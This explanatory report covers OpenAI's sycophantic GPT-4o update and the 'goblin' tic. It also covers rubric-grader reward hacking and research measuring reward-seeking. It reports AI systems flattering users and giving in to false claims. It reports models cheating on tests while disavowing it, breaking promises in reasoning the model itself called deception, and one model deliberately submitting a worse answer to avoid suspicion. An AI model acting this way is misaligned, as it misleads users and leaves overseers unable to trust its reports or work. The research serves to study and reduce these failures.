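ChatGPT users can rate an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down as soon as they have read it. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on these ratings when it trained an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people. A year later the company traced another ChatGPT habit, frequently mentioning goblins, to a reward for playful writing. Almost everything known about how the two habits arose comes from OpenAI's own accounts, which give few figures.

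### The April 2025 update

OpenAI trains ChatGPT updates with several reward signals at once. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), these signals assess whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The relative weights of the signals shape the resulting model.

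An invented example shows why the weights matter. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while a signal based on users' ratings scores them 0.3 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.93 to 0.63. With equal weights, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65. The flattering answer wins whenever the users' signal has more than 40% of the weight, so two changes that each look harmless when tested separately can cause harm together.

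OpenAI explained the failure in roughly this way. The update combined changes to the use of feedback, ChatGPT's memory and the freshness of its data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users' ratings probably added to the shift, because users sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly. The company had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

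The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model praised users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and published a longer explanation on 2 May.

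The longer explanation is plausible but untested. OpenAI called it an "early assessment" and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". It did not publish the weights or an experiment that isolated the cause, such as retraining the update without the thumbs signal. It also did not explain how fresher data would weaken a reward signal. Shapira and colleagues showed mathematically that training can amplify a slight preference for agreement, but mathematics alone can't establish that this happened in April 2025.

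### Why the tests didn't stop it

OpenAI ran four kinds of checks before a release. Offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality, and the results generally looked good. Safety evaluations mostly covered harm that a malicious user might try to cause and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used it. Finally, experienced staff chatted with the model to judge how it behaved, which the company calls a "vibe check".

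Some of these testers felt that the model's tone and style were slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody had asked the testers to look for it, and none of the tests required for launch measured it. OpenAI therefore had to weigh a few experts' impressions against good test results and satisfied users. It launched the update because of the users' response, and a week later called that the wrong decision.

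The A/B test was a poor check on flattery because it relied on the same kind of judgement as the new reward. Suppose the model can flatter the user in one conversation in ten, and doing so raises approval in those conversations from 60% to 80%. Overall approval then rises by two percentage points, so the flattery looks like an improvement. The same test could easily have caught a fault that annoys people, such as code that doesn't run. The offline evaluations missed the flattery because none of them tested for sycophancy.

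OpenAI then changed its release process. It undertook to treat problems such as made-up information, deception and an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. It also promised sycophancy evaluations before release, more weight for hands-on testing and fuller notes on small updates. (It hadn't announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.)

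OpenAI also planned to add, in some cases, an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try a model and give feedback. If volunteers report only whether they like the model, this phase could repeat the error of the A/B test. The sycophancy evaluations are the more important change because they measure something that users' approval leaves out.

### Whether the flattery was reward hacking

The incident fits the informal definition of reward hacking fairly well. Users' ratings were a reasonable proxy for usefulness, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so OpenAI hadn't intended the flattery. The stricter definition by Laidlaw and colleagues also requires the tuned model to do worse than the one it started from. OpenAI evidently thought the new model was worse, because it went back to the earlier version.

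The evidence about the proxy is weaker. OpenAI published no reward scores, so outsiders have to assume that the combined reward rose during training, as it normally does. The new weights may also have favoured flattery from the start, in which case the reward was the wrong target.

The decision to launch is a clearer case. OpenAI chose the new model over the old one largely because users approved of it, and later judged the new one to be worse. This was selection on a proxy, as in best-of-n sampling, except that the company was choosing between whole models instead of answers.

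### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

The restored GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model until 7 August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced it. Users protested, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from the eight months around these two withdrawals. Wu sorted them with a language model and found that people valued a relationship built up over long use, and doubted that the replacements were adequate and that the decisions were reasonable.

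In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), two researchers read 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar, and about 13% described depending on it for work. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they can't show how most users felt.

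The second withdrawal brought similar grief. *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o and Users Are Mourning Its 'Death'* (Small, 2026) reports that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model. In its retirement notice, OpenAI (2026) wrote that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates the model's appeal, because free users had lost access to it in August, as Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown* points out. The campaign was still going in October 2026. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes a proposal that OpenAI publish the trained model so that the company wouldn't have to keep running it.

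These protests are weak evidence that users wanted flattery, because the most flattering version of GPT-4o lasted only a few days and the protesters were mourning later versions. Many of them wanted a tool they had built their work around, or resented losing the choice. Still, OpenAI acknowledged that some paying users had preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth", and said that their feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users' preferences can therefore influence a model long after a developer has removed a particular reward signal.

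*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher who regards the attachment itself as a safety concern, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to resist its withdrawal. By October 2026, people had filed at least 13 lawsuits alleging harm from GPT-4o, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. The lawsuits don't by themselves establish that the chatbot caused the harm.

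### Sycophancy in the assistants of 2026

OpenAI says GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two thirds compared with its predecessor. Digital Trends mentions outside research that also points to progress. Researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the nonprofit laboratory Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions.

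Long arguments still make the models give in. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who is wrong and never concedes, with a new argument in every turn for up to 25 turns. They used 100 questions that rest on a false claim and 100 requests for advice that rest on a stereotype. An assistant "collapsed" if it asserted the false claim or the stereotype as generally true, in its own voice and without conditions.

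| Model | False fact, by turn 5 | False fact, by turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 5 | Stereotype, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

OpenAI's model did best, but a five-turn test would have missed more than half of the cases in which it eventually gave in to a false claim. In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road, and DeepSeek's model agreed at turn 12. Its written reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to correct the user, but the reply left out the correction.

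Few real users would argue for 25 turns, so these rates don't estimate how often assistants give way in ordinary use. They also include the 2% to 8% of false-fact questions on which a model failed to state the correct position at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 was both the judge and one of the models tested, though a person who checked 100 turns agreed with its verdicts on 88% of them.

The test left out GPT-4o, so it can't show how much ChatGPT has improved. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evidence up to 1 October 2026 and finds few comparable measurements for the newest models. Informal trials don't settle the matter. In TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist found that ChatGPT rejected the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, even when the journalist claimed to have researched it. But after a short chat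 about the experiment, ChatGPT told the journalist that their intelligence was "clearly above average".

### How ChatGPT learned to mention goblins

As one remedy for the flattery, OpenAI had promised to let users choose between several default personalities. Training for one of these, called Nerdy, produced the second failure, an odd habit of mentioning goblins. The Nerdy system prompt told the model to be a wise mentor who undercuts pretension with playful language.

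OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear signs of the problem to November 2025. Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but neither increase seemed alarming at the time.

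After GPT-5.4 came out, the creatures became even more common, and OpenAI checked which users were seeing them. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as high under Nerdy as elsewhere, so a general internet trend was an unlikely explanation.

OpenAI then looked for a cause in training. It used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with those words.

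The audit makes that reward the most likely cause, but the percentage shows only the direction of the difference, not its size. Answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, so the reward could have favoured the playfulness rather than the goblins themselves. Replacing the goblin in each answer with an ordinary word and scoring it again would help separate the two explanations, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this.

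### Why retiring the personality didn't end the habit

OpenAI gave the Nerdy reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. But it tracked the words during training and found that mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. For example, if the rate with the prompt had tripled from 1% to 3%, a rate of 0.01% without it would have risen to about 0.03%.

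This can happen because a personality of this kind is an instruction placed before the conversation, and the same network produces the answers with or without it. Training with the instruction changes the network's parameters, and some of those changes also affect answers given without it. Training won't reduce mentions of goblins in ordinary chats unless another signal discourages them there.

The habit could also travel through training data. OpenAI describes a loop with five steps:

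1. A reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the playful answers contain an unusual word.
3. The model uses that word more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. OpenAI puts some of those answers into the examples for supervised training.
5. Training on the examples makes the word come even more readily.

Only the first three steps depend on the reward, so a later model can learn to mention goblins from the examples even if no reward for doing so remains.

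OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking. But GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy option, used them more than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. Its supervised training data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". "Raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were part of the same habit, but most uses of "frog" were justified. OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. It doesn't say whether that training also included the Nerdy reward, so the supervised data may not be the whole explanation.

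OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. For GPT-5.5 it had to fall back on an instruction in Codex, which discourages the model from mentioning creatures but doesn't train the habit out of it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless it is clearly relevant to the user's request. OpenAI also published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

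### Goblins in a controlled experiment

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied this kind of spread in two small open models. They trained each model on answers containing the word "goblin", always with the same system prompt, then measured how often it used the word under that prompt and others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", one of the models, Qwen3-4B, mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under the others. When the training prompt described a distinctive character, Playful Mentor, the habit was mostly confined to that prompt, where the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher than under the others.

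Their explanation is that a model has a default character that influences its answers under every prompt. Training under a generic prompt changes this default, so a habit learned there appears widely, while training under an unusual prompt mostly changes behaviour tied to that prompt. To test this, they trained 120 models, covering four behaviours and 15 prompts, and compared the network's internal activity under each prompt with its activity under no prompt. A habit tended to stay more confined to its training prompt when this difference was larger before training. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

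This is compatible with OpenAI's experience with Nerdy, another playful mentor, because the habit in ChatGPT also appeared mostly under that personality. In a product with hundreds of millions of users, even a small spread beyond it is easy to notice. Earlier training also affects how far the habit spreads. When Zhao and colleagues first taught the goblin habit with no system prompt and then again under a distinctive character, the gap between that character and other prompts shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8, averaged over three characters. Goblins in OpenAI's general training data could have made later training under Nerdy spread in the same way. The experiment can't confirm this, since it used small models and direct examples of the habit instead of a reward for playfulness.

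The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on programming problems with a faulty checker, which accepted a test the model had written itself. The model cheated in 49.8% of its answers under the training prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating. The researchers then added a penalty for any change in how the model answered without a system prompt. Cheating fell to 0.2% or less under every prompt they tried, and the model kept most of its improvement at solving the problems. An ordinary KL penalty under the training prompt also stopped the cheating but lost much of the improvement, although accuracy varied by several points between runs.

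In the supervised goblin experiment, a penalty based on the same idea cut Qwen3-4B's goblin rate under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5% and left the habit intact under the training prompt. A developer could use such a penalty to confine a personality's quirks without knowing in advance what they would be.

### Whether the goblins were reward hacking

Under the Nerdy prompt, the goblins resemble the counsellor's "Okay" and the story writer's "galactic". OpenAI wanted playful answers, its reward scored answers with creatures more highly, and the model mentioned creatures more often. It is unclear whether quality suffered. One goblin may be just what a playful mentor should offer, and OpenAI wrote that a single one could be charming. The problem was the repetition. OpenAI published no measure of whether Nerdy answers got worse or whether people who had chosen that personality minded.

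The definition fits less well in other chats. The Nerdy reward didn't apply to ordinary answers, so mentioning a goblin in one didn't raise that proxy. The habit there is better described as a side effect of training on the reward. In GPT-5.5, it may have come largely from imitating earlier answers. A developer who checked only for behaviour that the current reward favours could miss such a habit, because the reward that started it might already have been removed.

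The two failures also had to be detected differently. Wu and colleagues distinguish verbal tics, which can be found by counting phrases, from sycophancy, which requires a judgement about whether the model should have agreed. OpenAI's ordinary evaluations hadn't flagged the goblins, but once a researcher suggested the word, a count showed the increase. No particular word marks flattery, since an assistant can praise a bad plan in different words every time. Even with a word to search for, OpenAI didn't retire the personality behind the goblins until March 2026, four months after first measuring them in November 2025.

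## Models trained against rubrics, tests and graders they can reason about

The rewards behind ChatGPT's flattery and its goblins scored loosely defined qualities, users' approval in the first case and playfulness in the second. Rubrics and automatic tests are more explicit. A model can satisfy them while missing their purpose, much like a person gaming a rule, except that the person has to know the rule and the model may never have seen the rubric or test during training. Some recent models reason about their graders anyway, and researchers have begun to measure how much this reasoning affects the models' behavior.

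### How a grader applies written criteria

Written criteria go back at least to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method from Anthropic that used one fixed set of principles for every task. Many developers now use a separate rubric for each prompt. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), of the data company Scale AI, describe the usual arrangement in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Each criterion has a weight, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it shouldn't. A language model decides yes or no for each criterion, and the reward is

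(weights of wanted criteria met + weights of unwanted criteria avoided) / (sum of all weights),

with the minus signs dropped.

Suppose a user asks about a persistent cough. The rubric gives 5 points for naming the likely cause, 3 for saying when to seek urgent care, 2 for warning about a particular drug interaction, and −4 for recommending antibiotics without a reason. An answer that names the cause, covers urgent care and leaves out antibiotics earns (5 + 3 + 4) / 14, or 0.86. If the answer also vaguely suggests asking a pharmacist, and the grader counts that as the drug warning, the reward rises to 1. Training then makes such vague suggestions more common.

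A developer can read a rubric, see which criteria an answer met and rewrite any that cause problems, whereas a reward model gives a score without reasons.

The grader is still biased. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a grader's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. The biases can favour long answers, flattery and answers that assert their own correctness. In these terms, reward hacking happens when training raises the bias instead of the quality. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about AI feedback in general, which replaces people's judgement with another model's approximation of it, including that model's blind spots.

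### A rubric score that rose while the answers got worse

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions. They trained it twice on each subject, once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with gpt-oss-120b, a more accurate open model from OpenAI that costs much more to run. A panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the same answers against the same rubrics, so any gap between the training grader's score and the panel's came from the graders.

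Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training grader had started to credit. They calculated what share of those credits all three panel members rejected, giving heavier criteria more weight. They also had the panel compare the trained model's answers with the starting model's on a seven-point scale, this time without the rubric.

| Training grader | Subject | Grader's agreement with panel before training | New credits the panel rejected | Change in overall quality, judged without the rubric |
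|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39% → 65% | −2.26 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63% → 75% | −1.65 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no trend | −0.95 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no trend | −0.31 |

With the weaker grader, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Some of the rejected credits at the start may be noise, because a grader that judges a criterion inconsistently will sometimes credit it by chance. The increase in rejected credits is therefore stronger evidence than their level. Two larger versions of the policy, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same increase in medicine.

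HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, gave a similar result. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The one trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving at the end.

The grader's errors fell into three groups of roughly equal size. In 36% of about 53,000 cases, a criterion required several things and the grader accepted an answer with only some of them. In 35%, it credited something the answer only implied or left without the required support. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of the specific claim. Its instructions were to mark a criterion as met only if every part was, so stating the rule wasn't enough to make the grader follow it. The stronger grader made about a seventh as many of these errors, in nearly the same proportions.

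A better grader can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. For the medical model trained with gpt-oss-120b, panel members preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4% without it. The trained model's answers were more complete (+1.07 points out of seven) but less accurate (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91).

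The likely reason is how the rubrics were weighted. About 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain format, and less than 9% went to checking that claims were true or that something undesirable was absent. The facts that belong in a good answer are easy to list, but nobody can list every way an answer might mislead. During training, the share of required-content criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of truth and restraint criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers also grew longer and included more false claims.

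Mahmoud and colleagues describe this explanation as a correlation because they didn't change the balance of a rubric to see whether quality recovered. They also ran each set-up only once. The panel's marks on individual criteria had agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other, but the overall preference for the starting model comes from language models alone. Even so, a panel's preference for short answers would not easily explain the loss of accuracy.

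### Earlier stopping, changing rubrics and better rubrics

In the runs with the weaker grader, developers could not have used the training reward to stop before quality fell, because the reward was highest at or near the end of training. Having three leading models grade every criterion would reveal the decline, but it would be expensive.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs no outside grader. They show the policy the rubric, have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions, and then compute how probable those same answers are under the policy without the rubric. If they are about as probable without the rubric as with it, the policy has learned to write answers that fit the rubric without seeing it. In each of the four main runs, this measure followed the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. But it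 only tracks how well a policy has learned the rubric, so it can't reveal that the rubric is incomplete.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes a rubric harder to exploit by leaving a random part of it out of the reward at each step. Removing 30 to 50% of the criteria worked best. For models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, this raised the scores given by a stronger judge by up to 3% on a hard version of HealthBench and up to 7% on a set of research questions. It also narrowed the gap between that judge's scores and those of the judge used in training. The gains are modest, and removing criteria does not help the rubric cover faults it already missed.

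*RubricArmor* (2026) therefore proposes repairing the rubric's defects before reinforcement learning begins. Other researchers add criteria against specific hacks. Mahmoud and colleagues cite a 2025 study by He and colleagues in which models fooled the grader by writing long assessments of their own answers, and the researchers added criteria against this. Like the keywords TikTok adds when new spellings appear and the penalties that Baldo and colleagues used on their counsellor, such criteria can only cover habits that someone has already noticed.

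### A rule the model has not read

A person gaming a rule could exploit bad enforcement or wrong wording, and the rubric experiment has both. The grader gives credit to responses that meet only half of a criterion, and the rubric contains almost nothing about accuracy.

But the policy in that experiment saw only the questions during training, not the rubric, and the results don't require it to have inferred that a rubric existed. Training made longer answers with more claims more common because they scored well, just as it spread "Okay" among the counsellor's replies. Writing the standard down helped the grader and the developer, but it gave the policy no more knowledge of the rule than training against a reward model would have.

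Models that solve tasks in several steps often write out their reasoning and may have seen many programming exercises with similar tests. Wang and colleagues note that these tests are narrow because they reward the final result regardless of how the model reached it. NIST, the US standards agency, links the growing problem of reward hacking to developers' use of reinforcement learning for complex tasks such as software development.

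METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models from several developers got impossibly high scores by cheating on the nonprofit's test tasks. The models showed they knew users wouldn't want this, and they disavowed cheating when asked. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) adds that agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) sometimes cheat after mentioning an instruction not to. It cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included a written rationale. Many of these presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving, so a written rationale doesn't always mean the model recognised a conflict with what the developer wanted.

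A model may also take the grader into account without saying so. Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In another case, a Claude Mythos model got hold of the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites both accounts from Anthropic's system cards.

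### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, wanted a measure that doesn't depend on what a model writes about its reasons. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. This can be detected only when what the grader rewards differs from what the developer wants. If both favor honesty, a model behaves the same way whichever one it follows, so ordinary tests can't distinguish between the two.

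The researchers create a disagreement between the grader and users by changing the model's beliefs. They describe a fictional world in which, for example, OpenAI's automatic grader gives higher scores to code that builds lists in a single line, while users prefer explicit loops. They use a language model to turn each side's preference into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. They train one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped, then give both copies the same programming tasks.

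If R is the share of solutions that build lists in a single line, the measure is

R(grader wants single lines, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want single lines).

A positive result means the model leans toward the grader, and a negative result means it leans toward users. Suppose one copy learns that the grader prefers lists built in a single line, and it builds them that way 70% of the time. The other copy learns that users prefer this, and it does so 40% of the time. The result is 30 points in the grader's favour. Both copies learned of the same preferences from similar documents, so the only planned difference is which preference belongs to the grader and which to users.

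The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but the model might have disbelieved it or realised it was being tested. The model also had to learn that users preferred the opposite style. Otherwise, it might assume that users agreed with the grader, and switch styles to please the users. In early trials with only one stated preference, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured single-line lists, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and changed its code.

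The documents describe only what graders and others want, never how AI models behave, because a model might simply copy the behaviour it had read about.

To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. For the version trained to please the grader, the gap between grader and users was 81 percentage points. On three other sets of tasks, the method still worked for two versions, but the one trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader.

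### Promises in the training of o3

Højmark and colleagues then measured four checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) from a run that produced versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

The first experiments used harmless choices of coding style and averaged the results over 14 sets of tasks. Late checkpoints sided with the grader more than early ones did, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the models' preference for one side over the other changed little, so later checkpoints weren't just becoming more responsive to anything they read about an authority.

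A further experiment used honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but it couldn't finish its programming task without that tool. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise:

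| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader wanted the task finished roughly doubled the model's odds of breaking a promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by almost 70 at the late one. The difference between the checkpoints was also large on a second task, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report.

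Before reading any documents about the grader, the late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time. Reading that the grader rewarded finishing the task barely changed this rate, while reading that it rewarded honesty lowered it to 9%. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate, possibly because both discussed honesty at length. The late checkpoint's 9% rate is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because the model would have broken its promise far more often if it had believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task.

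In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled from the documents that OpenAI's leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure. After reasoning that the grader would check whether the tests passed, it made the promise and broke it, a plan it called "explicit deception" in its reasoning. The researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, so the rates are better evidence. In a wider set of tests, the o3 checkpoints reasoned in writing about graders in 30 to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%.

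Here the model's belief about the rule changes its behaviour, just as creators' beliefs about a filter led them to respell words to get past it. Højmark and colleagues leave open whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, because their measure would give the same result in both cases.

### What training to cheat does to reward-seeking

A model can learn one trick that earns reward without developing a general tendency to follow graders. To test whether training on such tricks produces that tendency, Højmark and colleagues used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks with automatic tests. Both models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 (an open Chinese model), had learned to pass the tests without solving the problems.

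On short Python tasks where gpt-oss-120b could use either single-line lists or loops, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. The documents never mentioned the tricks the model had learned, and list style is unrelated to cheating on a test. This suggests that the model had learned something broader about satisfying graders.

Kimi K2.5 changed much less, from 2 to 15 points. Redwood's staff had also found that it was slower to start reward-seeking and reasoned about it less openly. The documents may also have suited it poorly, since they described OpenAI's grader and leadership, which are less relevant to a model from another company.

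The o3 figures may not predict how deployed assistants will behave, because they come from one training run, on checkpoints without the safety training that a released model would receive, and most of the tasks were short. The rise over training was clear on the short Python tasks and the promise task, but smaller and less certain on two other sets, one of which used more realistic programming exercises. Copies of the model didn't always recall the documents during a task, and the researchers had to adjust their method many times before it worked reliably. A small gap in a new model could therefore mean that the training failed to give it the belief.

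Training on thousands of fictional documents might also change a model in unintended ways. The researchers didn't compare the copies with the originals on a wide range of unrelated prompts. They checked several other explanations for the rise in o3, including that later checkpoints absorb the documents better, and judged that none accounted for it.

### Programming tasks and conversations

These measurements of reward-seeking mostly used programming tasks, and the models that learned to cheat had trained against automatic tests. The report-falsification task suggests that the tendency isn't confined to programming, but the results give little direct evidence about an assistant trained on people's choices between answers. Højmark and colleagues suggest that such an assistant might be most aware of what earns reward in conversation, but they didn't test this. They also note that the same model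 could please users by habit in ordinary chat and reason about graders on programming tasks. Most current assistants get both kinds of training, so they may show both patterns.

The rubric experiment is closer to preference training, because a language model judged open-ended answers that no program could check for correctness. But it used no human raters, and there was no sign that the policy reasoned about its grader. No experiment described here shows a model learning how human raters judge answers and then deliberately exploiting their weaknesses.

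When a model exploits a bad test, developers would normally add examples where the test and the true goal disagree, and reward the intended behaviour. This remedy is less useful when models can reason about their grader, because a reward-seeking model that correctly guesses what the new grader rewards will score well on those examples too. Training may then correct the model's beliefs about graders without changing its tendency to do whatever they reward. Højmark and colleagues find some support for this in a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, where training against scheming carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

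### Wider misbehaviour, and permission to take the shortcut

Rewarding a model for behaviour its developers didn't intend can also make it misbehave on other kinds of task, which researchers call emergent misalignment. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues reported this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). In Højmark and colleagues' account, a model rewarded for open reward hacking learns to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task properly, and that lesson applies far beyond the original task.

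Wang and colleagues' survey says the behaviours that can follow include hiding intentions and pretending to comply, and that some of these behaviours persist after later safety training. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 that also found more serious misbehaviour in models that had learned to cheat during training.

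Supervised finetuning can produce the effect without reinforcement learning. The forum post *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes models trained to imitate examples of reward hacking that did little harm. This training raised the rate of successful reward hacking on tasks involving serious harm from 28% to 78%. In a separate test, training on examples with no oversight to evade raised the rate of hacking that required evading oversight from 23% to 50%. GPT-4.1 was affected more than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. All the tasks were invented and had a similar structure, so going from minor to serious harm was probably a smaller step than it sounds.

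Ideally, developers would remove every shortcut, but they can't count on finding them all. With inoculation prompting, which MacDiarmid and colleagues also studied, developers instead use the training prompt to tell the model that taking the shortcut is acceptable.

Allowing the shortcut in the prompt can change what the model learns even if the model takes it just as often. Suppose a model gets full reward for passing a faulty test without solving the problem. If the prompt asks for a proper solution, the reward reinforces acting against the developer's wishes when that earns a higher score, but if the prompt allows the shortcut, the same action is consistent with following instructions. Højmark and colleagues attribute the benefit to a smaller gap between what the developer intended and what the grader rewards. In terms of rule gaming, the developer has changed the rule so that the shortcut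 no longer breaks it.

The protection is partial. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Dubiński and colleagues, whose title says that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment "behind contextual triggers". A model might behave well in most settings and badly in those that resemble its training. The model has still practised the shortcut, and a habit learned under one prompt can appear under others, as the goblins did.

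Developers can most easily give permission for a shortcut they know about and can describe. The equivalent for sycophancy is less clear. A prompt saying "it is fine to flatter the user" would need to separate flattery from the warmth that raters reasonably like. None of the inoculation work described here tested the method on raters' preferences.

### How often current models cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat while completing ordinary tasks as agents. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

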